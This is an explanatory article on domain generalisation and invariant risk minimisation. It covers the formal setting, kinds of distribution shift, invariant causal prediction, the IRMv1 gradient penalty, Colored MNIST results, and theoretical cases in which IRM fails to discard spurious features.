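# Domain generalisation and invariant risk minimisation: methods for distribution shift and how well they hold up

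## What problem does domain generalisation address?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, camera sites or drawing styles, so that it predicts well on a source it has never seen. Researchers call each source a domain, and any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on a distribution shift. Blanchard, Lee and Scott posed the problem for blood samples from new patients in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf gave it its present name in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013).

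### A classifier at a new camera

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained an image classifier on images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. With empty frames removed, the classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the familiar sites and 41.04% wrong at the new ones. The region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar, so new animals probably do not explain the gap.

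The background is a likely cause of the gap. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, and a network can lower its training error by learning which scenery goes with which animal. Beery and colleagues also trained on images cropped to the animal. Error fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, but error still more than doubled at a new site. Plausible causes of the remaining gap include lighting, camera type, viewing angle and the small amount of background left in each crop.

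That network dates from 2018, and the difficulty has persisted even though much larger pre-trained models have appeared since. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report results for CLIP, a model pre-trained on images paired with text, to which they added a small module trained on African data. It reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap images but only 16.17% on American ones. This comparison overstates the effect of place, because the two datasets also contain different species.

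The best-known illustration of the problem is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), in which a network learns to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in green pastures and camels from photographs taken mostly in deserts. The network minimises its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training domains but can change elsewhere. If 80% of cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% from another, the difference is evidence that the link is unstable. Shuffling the two sets together discards that evidence, which is why it is useful to record which domain each example came from.

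### The formal setting

Muandet and colleagues define a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. (Researchers in causal inference call this an "environment".) The learner receives labelled examples from $m$ training domains, drawn independently from each domain's distribution. The test domain has a different distribution, and the learner gets no data from it during training.

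Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write the predictor as $f = w \circ \phi$. The representation $\phi$ turns an input into a set of features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a label. Many of the field's methods leave $w$ alone and try to change what $\phi$ computes. A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong each prediction is, and the risk of $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

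$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Nobody can compute a risk exactly, since that would take the whole distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses the average loss on a sample instead. With several domains it pools all $n$ examples and ignores where they came from:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

ERM is justified because, with enough independent examples and a family of predictors that is not too flexible, the average loss on the sample is close to the risk under the distribution that produced the sample. For the camera traps, that distribution is the mixture of ten sites, so the argument applies to new pictures from those sites but not to pictures from an eleventh.

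A bound for two-class problems, due to Ben-David and colleagues and set out by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, makes the missing pieces explicit. For a training ("source") domain $s$ and a test ("target") domain $t$,

$$R^t(f) \;\le\; R^s(f) + d(P^s_X, P^t_X) + \lambda .$$

Here $d$ measures how different the inputs are in the two domains, based on the pair of classifiers in the family whose rate of disagreement differs most between $s$ and $t$. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined risk that any single classifier in the family can reach on both domains. ERM reduces $R^s(f)$ but isn't designed to reduce $d$ or $\lambda$. In domain generalisation the learner has no data from the test domain, so it can't estimate $d$, which requires test inputs, or $\lambda$, which also requires their labels.

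### How it differs from domain adaptation

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test domain at training time. A hospital that wants to use a model from elsewhere can supply its own scans without diagnoses, and the algorithm can use them to estimate $d$ and try to reduce it. But the model must be retrained for every new hospital, whereas a domain generalisation method trains only once. Muandet and colleagues regard this retraining as the main drawback in medical diagnosis, where time is scarce.

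Domain generalisation also differs from domain adaptation in how it measures success. Adaptation aims for the best possible performance on one fixed target domain, while domain generalisation evaluates a single predictor on future domains (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*).

The border is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In the 2011 formulation the predictor took two inputs, the cell to classify and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, so it could adjust to that patient without retraining. Most later work drops the second input. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, a paper of 2023, places such "marginal transfer" between the two problems, along with test-time adaptation, in which a model adapts to unlabelled test samples as it meets them. <br>

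*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) reserves the term "domain generalisation", without a qualifier, for the case where no test data of any kind is available. In its first trial, Blanchard and colleagues' original adjustment reduced errors only slightly. After training on ten patients, it misclassified 2.29% of cells from 25 others, compared with 2.32% for simple pooling.

### What can change between domains

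A joint distribution factors in two ways, as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the usual names for shifts say which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while the labelling rule $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Muandet and colleagues give the example of blood-cell data, where the measured attributes of cells vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, but a cell with given chemical attributes is largely the same type of cell in everyone. Covariate shift does harm when the model cannot represent the labelling rule exactly, because training then produces an approximation that suits the training inputs but may be poor where the new inputs lie.

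Label shift means that the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. In the 2011 study, lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) made up 10% to 40% of a patient's cells. If lymphocytes looked the same in all patients, this would be pure label shift, and a classifier trained on patients with few lymphocytes would tend to miss some in a patient with many. Real blood data contain both label shift and the covariate shift described above.

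Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, where the correct answer for a given input changes, or the probability of that answer does. Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of tinted handwritten digits, has concept shift because the link between colour and label varies across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz contrast it with their six other datasets, where they argue that the domain changes the images but probably not the true mapping from image to label.

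Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on the predictor's input. If the input is the whole photograph, the correct label doesn't depend on the country, so a change of scenery is only a covariate shift. But the probability of "cow" given only the colour of the ground differs between countries, which is a concept shift. A representation that keeps the ground and discards the animal's shape therefore turns a covariate shift into a concept shift, which is a worse problem.

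### Good on average, or good in the worst case

"Predict well on an unseen domain" leaves open which unseen domain. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two goals that dominate the literature. One assumes a population $Q$ of domains and minimises the average risk over it. The other takes a set $\mathcal{E}$ of possible domains and minimises the largest risk in it:

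$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,R^e(f) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(f).$$

Minimising average error and minimising worst-case error can require different predictors, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect of the target, $X_2$, is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best linear predictor is roughly $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$, with a mean squared error of about 0.9. Predicting from the cause alone, $\hat Y = X_1$, gives a mean squared error of 10. If domains differ only in $\sigma^2$, it is sensible to use $X_2$. But if an outside intervention in some domain sets $X_2$ to a million, the first predictor misses by about 900,000, while $\hat Y = X_1$ is as accurate as before. The best predictor for average error therefore depends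 on how common such domains are. Minimising worst-case error over a set of domains that allows any value of $X_2$ requires using the cause alone, because any linear predictor that gives $X_2$ nonzero weight has unbounded risk.

Eastwood and colleagues criticise both goals. A predictor that is good on average can do badly on a large subset of domains, and one built for the worst case can give up accuracy to guard against rare events. As a compromise, they propose minimising the risk level $t$ that $f$ stays below with probability at least $\alpha$ on a domain drawn at random from $Q$. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ minimises risk on the median domain, and $\alpha = 1$ essentially minimises it on the worst one. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the predictor must keep its risk below $t$ in 95% of hospitals.

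The average goal has a statistical theory, but its guarantees require many training domains. For the kernel methods that Blanchard and colleagues analysed in 2021, the bound on the gap between training error and average risk on new domains shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training domains. If each camera is a domain, a million more pictures from the same ten cameras would not make up for having too few cameras. Common image benchmarks have only a handful of training domains, and at $N = 3$ a bound of this form guarantees very little.

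### The leave-one-domain-out test

Researchers rely on experiment to judge how well a method generalises to new domains. In a leave-one-domain-out test, they train on all but one of a dataset's domains and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain and usually report the mean. The image dataset PACS has four domains (art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches), so the test takes four rounds of training. The mean can hide large differences between domains. For example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training on PACS reached 97.8% accuracy with photographs left out but 78.0% with cartoons left out.

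The test measures either goal only roughly. Four styles chosen for a benchmark are not a random sample from a population of styles, and the worst of the four may be far from the worst possible. The test is also easy to confuse with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, a model-selection method that holds out one of the *training* domains to choose hyperparameters and does not use the test domain.

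### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label all of these images correctly using either the animal's shape or the ground. Suppose also that two test domains contain the same photographs of cows on sand, but the correct labels follow shape in one and the ground in the other. Any predictor that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, and the training data can't show which domain the classifier will face. People dismiss the second domain because they already know what a cow is, but they might have no such knowledge about blood chemistry.

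More training domains help because they can expose a link that varies, but someone still has to assume that what held steady across those domains will hold steady in the next one. Eastwood and colleagues state formally that the worst-case problem is impossible to solve from a finite set of domains without restrictions on how domains may differ. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through learning theory. With unrestricted domains, the relevant VC dimension (a measure of how many patterns a family of predictors can fit) is infinite, so the standard way to prove a guarantee fails. The paper obtains a guarantee, given enough training domains, by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with the same covariance up to scale.

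Seeing the test inputs does not solve this problem either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that a domain adaptation method can, with high probability, return a classifier with error above one half, even when the labelling rule stays the same and the two input distributions are close by a standard measure.

Even the 2021 analysis by Blanchard and colleagues, which proves that their method approaches the best achievable average risk "with no assumptions on the data generating distributions", assumes that training and test domains are independent draws from one population. That is already a strong claim about what stays the same, and a camera network that expands from Arizona to Tanzania would violate it. If a domain's inputs carry no information about its labelling rule, even the best achievable risk will be no better than the result of pooling the training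 data.

The assumptions that make proofs possible are hard to check. Eastwood and colleagues call structural assumptions about shifts difficult to justify and impossible to test in practice, and *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that "sufficient and diverse training domains", a condition in several guarantees, is impractical to meet. Choosing a method therefore means choosing which assumption to rely on. Invariant risk minimisation depends on the assumption that some set of features exists on which a single classifier is optimal in every domain.

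## What does invariant risk minimisation require, and how is it trained?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) builds on causal inference, where statisticians had already used data from several domains to distinguish the variables that cause a target from those that are only correlated with it.

### Causes as stable predictors

If experimenters disturb any variables except the target $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same, because the process that produces $Y$ is unchanged. The distribution of $Y$ given one of its effects will often change. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used this difference to develop a method for finding causes, which later papers call invariant causal prediction.

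The linear version assumes that for some set $S^*$ of variables, in every domain $e$,

$$Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e .$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ are the same in every domain and are nonzero only for variables in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the variables in $S^*$. For each subset of the variables, the method regresses $Y$ on that subset and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across domains. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets share. If only $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ pass, the method returns $X_1$.

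Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout data. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. The difference was no longer significant once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so YPL273W is accepted as a possible cause.

With tests at the 5% level, the method returns only members of $S^*$ with probability at least 95%. This is because $S^*$ passes its own test with that probability, and when it does, the intersection can't contain anything outside $S^*$. However, the method can miss causes. With only one domain, the empty set is a valid answer, so the method identifies none. More domains can only enlarge the set of causes it can identify. The experimenters don't have to know what changed between domains, as long as nothing intervened on $Y$.

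Searching over subsets of variables does not transfer easily to photographs. Thirty variables already have more than a billion subsets, and an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. More fundamentally, no subset of pixels causes the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the search with a learned representation.

### One classifier for every domain

As before, the predictor is $w \circ \phi$, a classifier $w$ applied to a representation $\phi$. IRM is the following problem over the training domains $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$:

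$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\phi)=\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ in every domain } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The problem has two levels because the constraint contains a minimisation problem for each domain. A representation $\phi$ is admissible only if a single classifier $w$, applied to its features, minimises the risk in every domain. Among the admissible pairs $(\phi, w)$, the outer minimisation picks the one with the lowest total risk. This step is needed because a representation that discards all information about the input can also satisfy the constraint, but is useless for prediction.

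For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), if $w$ can be any function, the constraint means that the expected value of $Y$ given the features must be the same in every domain, at every feature value the domains share. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the classification case as $Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$, where $E$ is the domain. For example, once a scan's features are known, learning which hospital it came from gives no further information about the diagnosis.

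This condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, which also fixes the distribution of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues allow new domains to change how the other variables arise and how noisy $Y$ is, within a finite range, as long as the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same. They state that, in this setting, a predictor is invariant across all possible domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$.

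IRM also requires the unwanted correlation to differ between the training domains. If the domains are statistically identical, the constraint doesn't exclude anything ordinary training would choose, and IRM reduces to ERM, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Splitting one shuffled dataset in two therefore doesn't help, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations or destroy the stable one.

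For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to all allowed domains if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With 20 inputs and $r = 10$, that means more than 12 domains. Their simulation had 20 inputs and only three domains, yet they report more accurate coefficients from IRM than from ERM or invariant causal prediction. Fewer domains than the theorem requires therefore seem to be enough, at least for data as simple as theirs. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

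### A regression with one cause and one effect

The cause-and-effect example from the previous section shows what the constraint excludes. The target $Y$ is the cause $X_1$ plus noise, both of variance $v$, and the effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Both inputs are noisy readings of $Y$, with noise variances $v$ and 1. The best linear predictor weights each reading in inverse proportion to its noise:

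$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{v+1}X_1 + \frac{v}{v+1}X_2 .$$

These weights depend on $v$, and so on the domain. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 whatever $v$ is.

At $v = 1$ the two-input predictor is the plain average of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Its mean squared error is 0.5, against 1 for the invariant predictor $\hat Y = X_1$, so ignoring the effect, $X_2$, doubles the error within this domain. If $X_2$ is instead *minus* $Y$ plus noise in a new domain, the average has an error of 3.5, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero, while the invariant predictor's error is still 1.

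Arjovsky and colleagues train on two domains, $v = 10$ and $v = 20$. For each possible choice of features, the table gives the best coefficients in each domain and the sum of the two domains' errors with those coefficients.

| Features kept | Best coefficients, $v=10$ | Best coefficients, $v=20$ | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.9 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 1.9 |
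| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| None | – | – | 60 |

Only the last two rows satisfy the constraint, and the outer minimisation then selects $X_1$. This makes the training error about sixteen times what it could be without the constraint, which is worth accepting only if $X_2$ may behave differently in future.

Invariant causal prediction fails here because the noise in $Y$ changes with the domain. Whichever subset of inputs is used, the spread of the errors differs between domains, so the test rejects even the correct subset. Minimising the larger of the two training errors doesn't work either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, its solutions are stationary points of some weighted average of the domain risks, and in this example minimising any such average gives $X_2$ a coefficient of at least 0.9.

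### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly would require training a classifier to convergence in every domain each time $\phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues make this practical in IRMv1 by replacing the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each domain.

Penalising the distance between $w$ and the domain's own best classifier, the most obvious choice, can stop gradient descent from reaching the right answer. Suppose the representation outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ controls how much of the effect $X_2$ gets through. The right answer is $c = 0$, but as $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best coefficient on $cX_2$ grows without limit to compensate. The distance therefore grows without limit too, and gradient descent can't reach $c = 0$.

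A better measure is the gradient of the domain's risk with respect to $w$. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, the gradient is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. For squared error, the gradient's squared length varies smoothly with $c$.

One loophole remains. Multiplying the features by a small number and $w$ by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks this penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ in advance. They lose nothing in principle, because $\phi$ can absorb whatever transformation $w$ would have made. For linear predictors they prove that a single number is enough, so they set $w = 1$ and let $\phi$ output the prediction itself:

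$$\min_\phi\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Nobody trains this "dummy" classifier. It stays at 1, and the optimiser changes only the parameters of $\phi$. For squared error, the gradient in the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-w\,\phi(X))^2\big]\Big|_{w=1} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X)\,(Y-\phi(X))\big].$$

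The penalty is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error. In classification, $\phi$ outputs scores that a fixed function turns into probabilities, and multiplying the scores by more than 1 makes every prediction more confident. A zero penalty then means that no uniform change in confidence would lower the loss in any training domain. This tests less than the original constraint, which compares $w$ with every alternative classifier. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) traces failures of IRM to this difference.

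In the regression example, ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains gives roughly $0.06X_1 + 0.94X_2$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is then about $+0.59$ in the domain with $v = 10$ and $-0.59$ in the one with $v = 20$. These gradients cancel, so ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they no longer cancel.

The penalty takes a few extra lines of code. At each step, the program multiplies the model's outputs by a variable equal to 1, computes the loss in each domain and differentiates it with respect to that variable. The penalty is the square of this gradient. Squaring an estimate from a small batch would overstate the penalty, because noise in the estimate also adds to the square. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same domain, which gives the right value on average.

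### What lambda trades off

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the training error. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is the sum of the domain risks, which is ERM with each domain counted equally. In the linear theory, the solution approaches that of the original constrained problem as $\lambda \to \infty$.

The weight on $X_2$ can shrink slowly as $\lambda$ grows. In the regression example with $v = 10$ and $v = 20$, the exact minimiser of the IRMv1 objective has a weight on $X_2$ of 0.94 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.24 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and still about 0.06 at $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Even the last of these predictors would make large errors in a domain that set $X_2$ to a million. These values don't carry over to other problems, because the scale of $\lambda$ depends on the loss and its units.

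Too large a $\lambda$ also hurts performance when the unstable feature carries useful information, or when suppressing it damages other features. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by inserting actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one training domain and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested on reviews with no inserted name, a matching name or a misleading name. Over the three versions together, ERM reached 73.9% accuracy, while IRMv1 reached 74.5% with $\lambda = 10$ but only 70.4% with $\lambda = 100$. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 percentage points relative to the unaltered review, and IRMv1's by 14.6 points at $\lambda = 10$ and 4.9 at $\lambda = 100$. The 4.9-point figure somewhat understates the effect on IRMv1, because it averages effects that partly cancel between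 positive and negative reviews.

The best $\lambda$ here therefore depends on which reviews the model will be used on. Someone who expects misleading names would choose 100, and someone who expects mostly ordinary reviews would choose 10. They can't tell from the training data alone which of them is right.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, an image dataset they built so that ERM would fail. They made it by turning MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a two-class problem in three steps.

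1. Digits 0–4 get the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Each label flips with probability 25%. Even a perfect reader of digits can then be right only 75% of the time.
3. Each image is red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the colour flips with a probability that depends on the domain: 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Across the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so a model that minimises training error should rely on colour. IRM's constraint rules out colour because the probability that a red image has label 1 is about 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other. The probability that the label matches the digit's shape is 75% in both training domains and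 at test.

These are the accuracies from 2019, with the "colour-blind" reference trained by ERM on greyscale versions of the same images:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Colour-blind ERM | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's accuracy of 17.1% was far worse than guessing but a little above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it made some use of shape. IRMv1 closed most of the gap to the colour-blind model, although nobody specified that colour was the problem. But it didn't become fully invariant. Among images with extreme scores, the probability of the label given the score still differed between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to having few such images to learn from.

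The result is a proof of concept, because the dataset has one spurious feature, its strength varies between the training domains by design, and there is certain to be a stable feature that can be used instead.

Training is sensitive to its settings. According to *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), the original network was small, with two hidden layers of 390 units each, and trained with a weak penalty for the first 190 steps and a large one after that. *DivIL* (2025), which reuses a common IRM recipe, lists a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 91,257 after the same 190 steps, found by random search over 50 trials. The delay probably matters because a model that outputs zero for every image has no penalty, so a large $\lambda$ from the first step could push the network towards that solution before it has learned anything about digits.

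*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which the network was trained with plain ERM for 400 steps before the IRM penalty was added, with $\lambda$ between 50 and 5,000. It suggests that such pre-training can likely replace careful schedules for the penalty, though it did not test this observation separately.

Grunenwald and colleagues later repeated the design with text. They flipped 20% of the labels, then inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and never at test. Test accuracy rose from 11.7% with ERM to 67.2% with IRMv1 on Amazon book reviews, from 41.7% to 79.8% on news articles, and from 14.7% to 72.8% on film plots. On new data from the training domains, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points less accurate than ERM. They trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language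 model from 2019, and kept DistilBERT's own parameters fixed, so the gains may not carry over to a large network that can adjust all its features during training.

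## When does invariant risk minimisation find stable features, and when does it fail?

IRM discards a spurious feature only if keeping it would violate the constraint in at least one training domain. The main negative results describe cases where IRM keeps a spurious feature. Most assume unlimited data from each domain, so these failures come from the objective itself and larger datasets would not fix them.

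### One domain for each spurious feature

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a two-class problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same class frequencies in every domain. Each example has stable features $z_c$ and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$, all Gaussian:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\,\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\,\sigma_e^2 I).$$

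The values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every domain, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change with the domain. The learner receives an input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information.

If $f$ and the representation are linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of training domains $E$ exceeds $d_e$. If it does, any useful representation that satisfies IRM's constraint excludes the spurious features $z_e$, barring special coincidences. If $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that includes spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower training risk than the stable features alone, so IRM's objective favours it.

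For example, two spurious features with variance 1 might have means $2y$ and $y$ in one domain, and $y$ and $2y$ in the other. Neither feature satisfies the invariance condition on its own, because its best weight changes between domains. But their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both domains, so its best weight stays the same.

If the data also include a stable feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, that feature alone classifies 84% of examples correctly, and combining it with the sum raises accuracy to 99% in both training domains. IRM therefore keeps the sum. Logistic regression on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives the same predictor, so the IRM constraint makes no difference here. In a new domain where the spurious means are $-2y$ and $-y$, this predictor's accuracy falls to about 7%, while the stable feature alone would still give 84%. A third training domain with means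 $3y$ and $y$ would have shown that the sum is unstable, because its best weight there is different.

In general, with $d_e$ spurious features and $E$ training domains, $d_e+1-E$ independent combinations of spurious features can survive. For example, 998 can survive with 1,000 spurious features and three training domains. PACS provides only three training domains, and a photograph probably contains far more spurious features than that, although nobody can count them.

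Arjovsky and colleagues gave a similar but slightly stricter sufficient condition, and they did not show what happens when it does not hold. In their simulation, IRM beat ERM with 20 inputs and three domains. This need not contradict the new theorem, because IRM can improve on ERM by removing some harmful combinations without removing all of them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor. This requires the surviving combination to separate the classes better than the stable features do, as it does in the example above, where the sum alone is right 98% of the time.

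### Nonlinear models

Extra domains help a linear model because each one rules out a combination of spurious features that the model could otherwise use. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this argument fails for nonlinear models by constructing a predictor that still relies on spurious features. They draw a ball around each class average of the spurious features in each training domain, large enough to hold nearly all the examples. The predictor's representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls and all the features outside them, and the classifier on top is the one ERM would choose.

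If the spurious features have variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\},$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon=1.5$, that is about 3 examples in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. But in a domain whose means lie far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it gets more than about 97% of examples wrong.

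This existence result shows that a tiny penalty on the training domains guarantees nothing about distant ones. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find a predictor that changes its behaviour at the edge of a ball. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM needs training domains that roughly cover the range of possible domains, and that ERM should do just as well in that case.

### A two-bit problem that IRMv1 gets wrong

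Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty tests less than the original constraint does. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with two input bits that imitate the shape and colour in Colored MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The stable bit $X_1$ is $Y$ flipped with probability 10%. The spurious bit $X_2$ is $Y$ flipped with probability $\beta$, which is 20% and 25% in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain.

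Only two predictors satisfy IRM's full constraint. One always outputs 0, and the other is $0.8X_1$, the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$. IRM selects $0.8X_1$ because it has the lower error.

With squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero whenever $\mathbb E[\phi(X)(\phi(X)-Y)]=0$ in each domain. Let $a$ be the prediction when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ the prediction when $X_1=+1$ and $X_2=-1$. Assume that reversing both bits reverses the prediction. The condition is then

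$$(0.9-0.8\beta)a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)b^2=(0.9-\beta)a+(\beta-0.1)b.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a solution that works for two values of $\beta$ works for all of them. Matching the terms that contain $\beta$ gives

$$(b-a)\,[\,0.8(a+b)-1\,]=0.$$

One possibility is $a=b$, so the predictor ignores $X_2$. The remaining terms then give 0 or 0.8, the two predictors that IRM allows. The other possibility is $a+b=1.25$, which gives $a\approx0.956$ and $b\approx0.294$, or the reverse. These predictors use $X_2$ but still have zero penalty in every domain. The table gives half the mean squared error of each candidate.

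| Predictor | Training, $\beta=20\%$ | Training, $\beta=25\%$ | Test, $\beta=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| $0.8X_1$ (IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| $a\approx0.956$, $b\approx0.294$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Among the predictors with zero penalty, the one in the third row has the lowest training error, so IRMv1 approaches it as $\lambda$ grows and ends up relying on $X_2$ more than ERM does. Adding any number of training domains with $\beta$ below 28% does not change this result.

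The failure here distorts confidence but doesn't reduce accuracy. Every predictor in the table except the last has the same sign as $X_1$, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every domain.

Neural networks reproduced the failure only partly. On Colored MNIST images with these flip rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. With the original flip rates, IRMv1 clearly outperformed ERM across 100 random choices of hyperparameters, but choosing the model with the best training objective would have given a higher test loss than always predicting 0. Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test domain to choose their hyperparameters.

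Exact IRM is also sensitive to random sampling noise. In a version with three training domains where it succeeds, shifting the flip rates by half a percentage point or less leaves the zero predictor as the only solution. IRMv1 tolerates such shifts at small $\lambda$ but jumps to the zero predictor at large $\lambda$. $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to suppress the spurious feature but small enough to allow for sampling noise.

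A more encouraging theorem holds for the full constraint. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities depend analytically on the domain's parameters (roughly, the probabilities over a small range of parameters determine them everywhere), then almost any two training domains are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in all domains. For continuous inputs, the proof needs infinitely many training domains, which is consistent with the Gaussian example, where two were too few.

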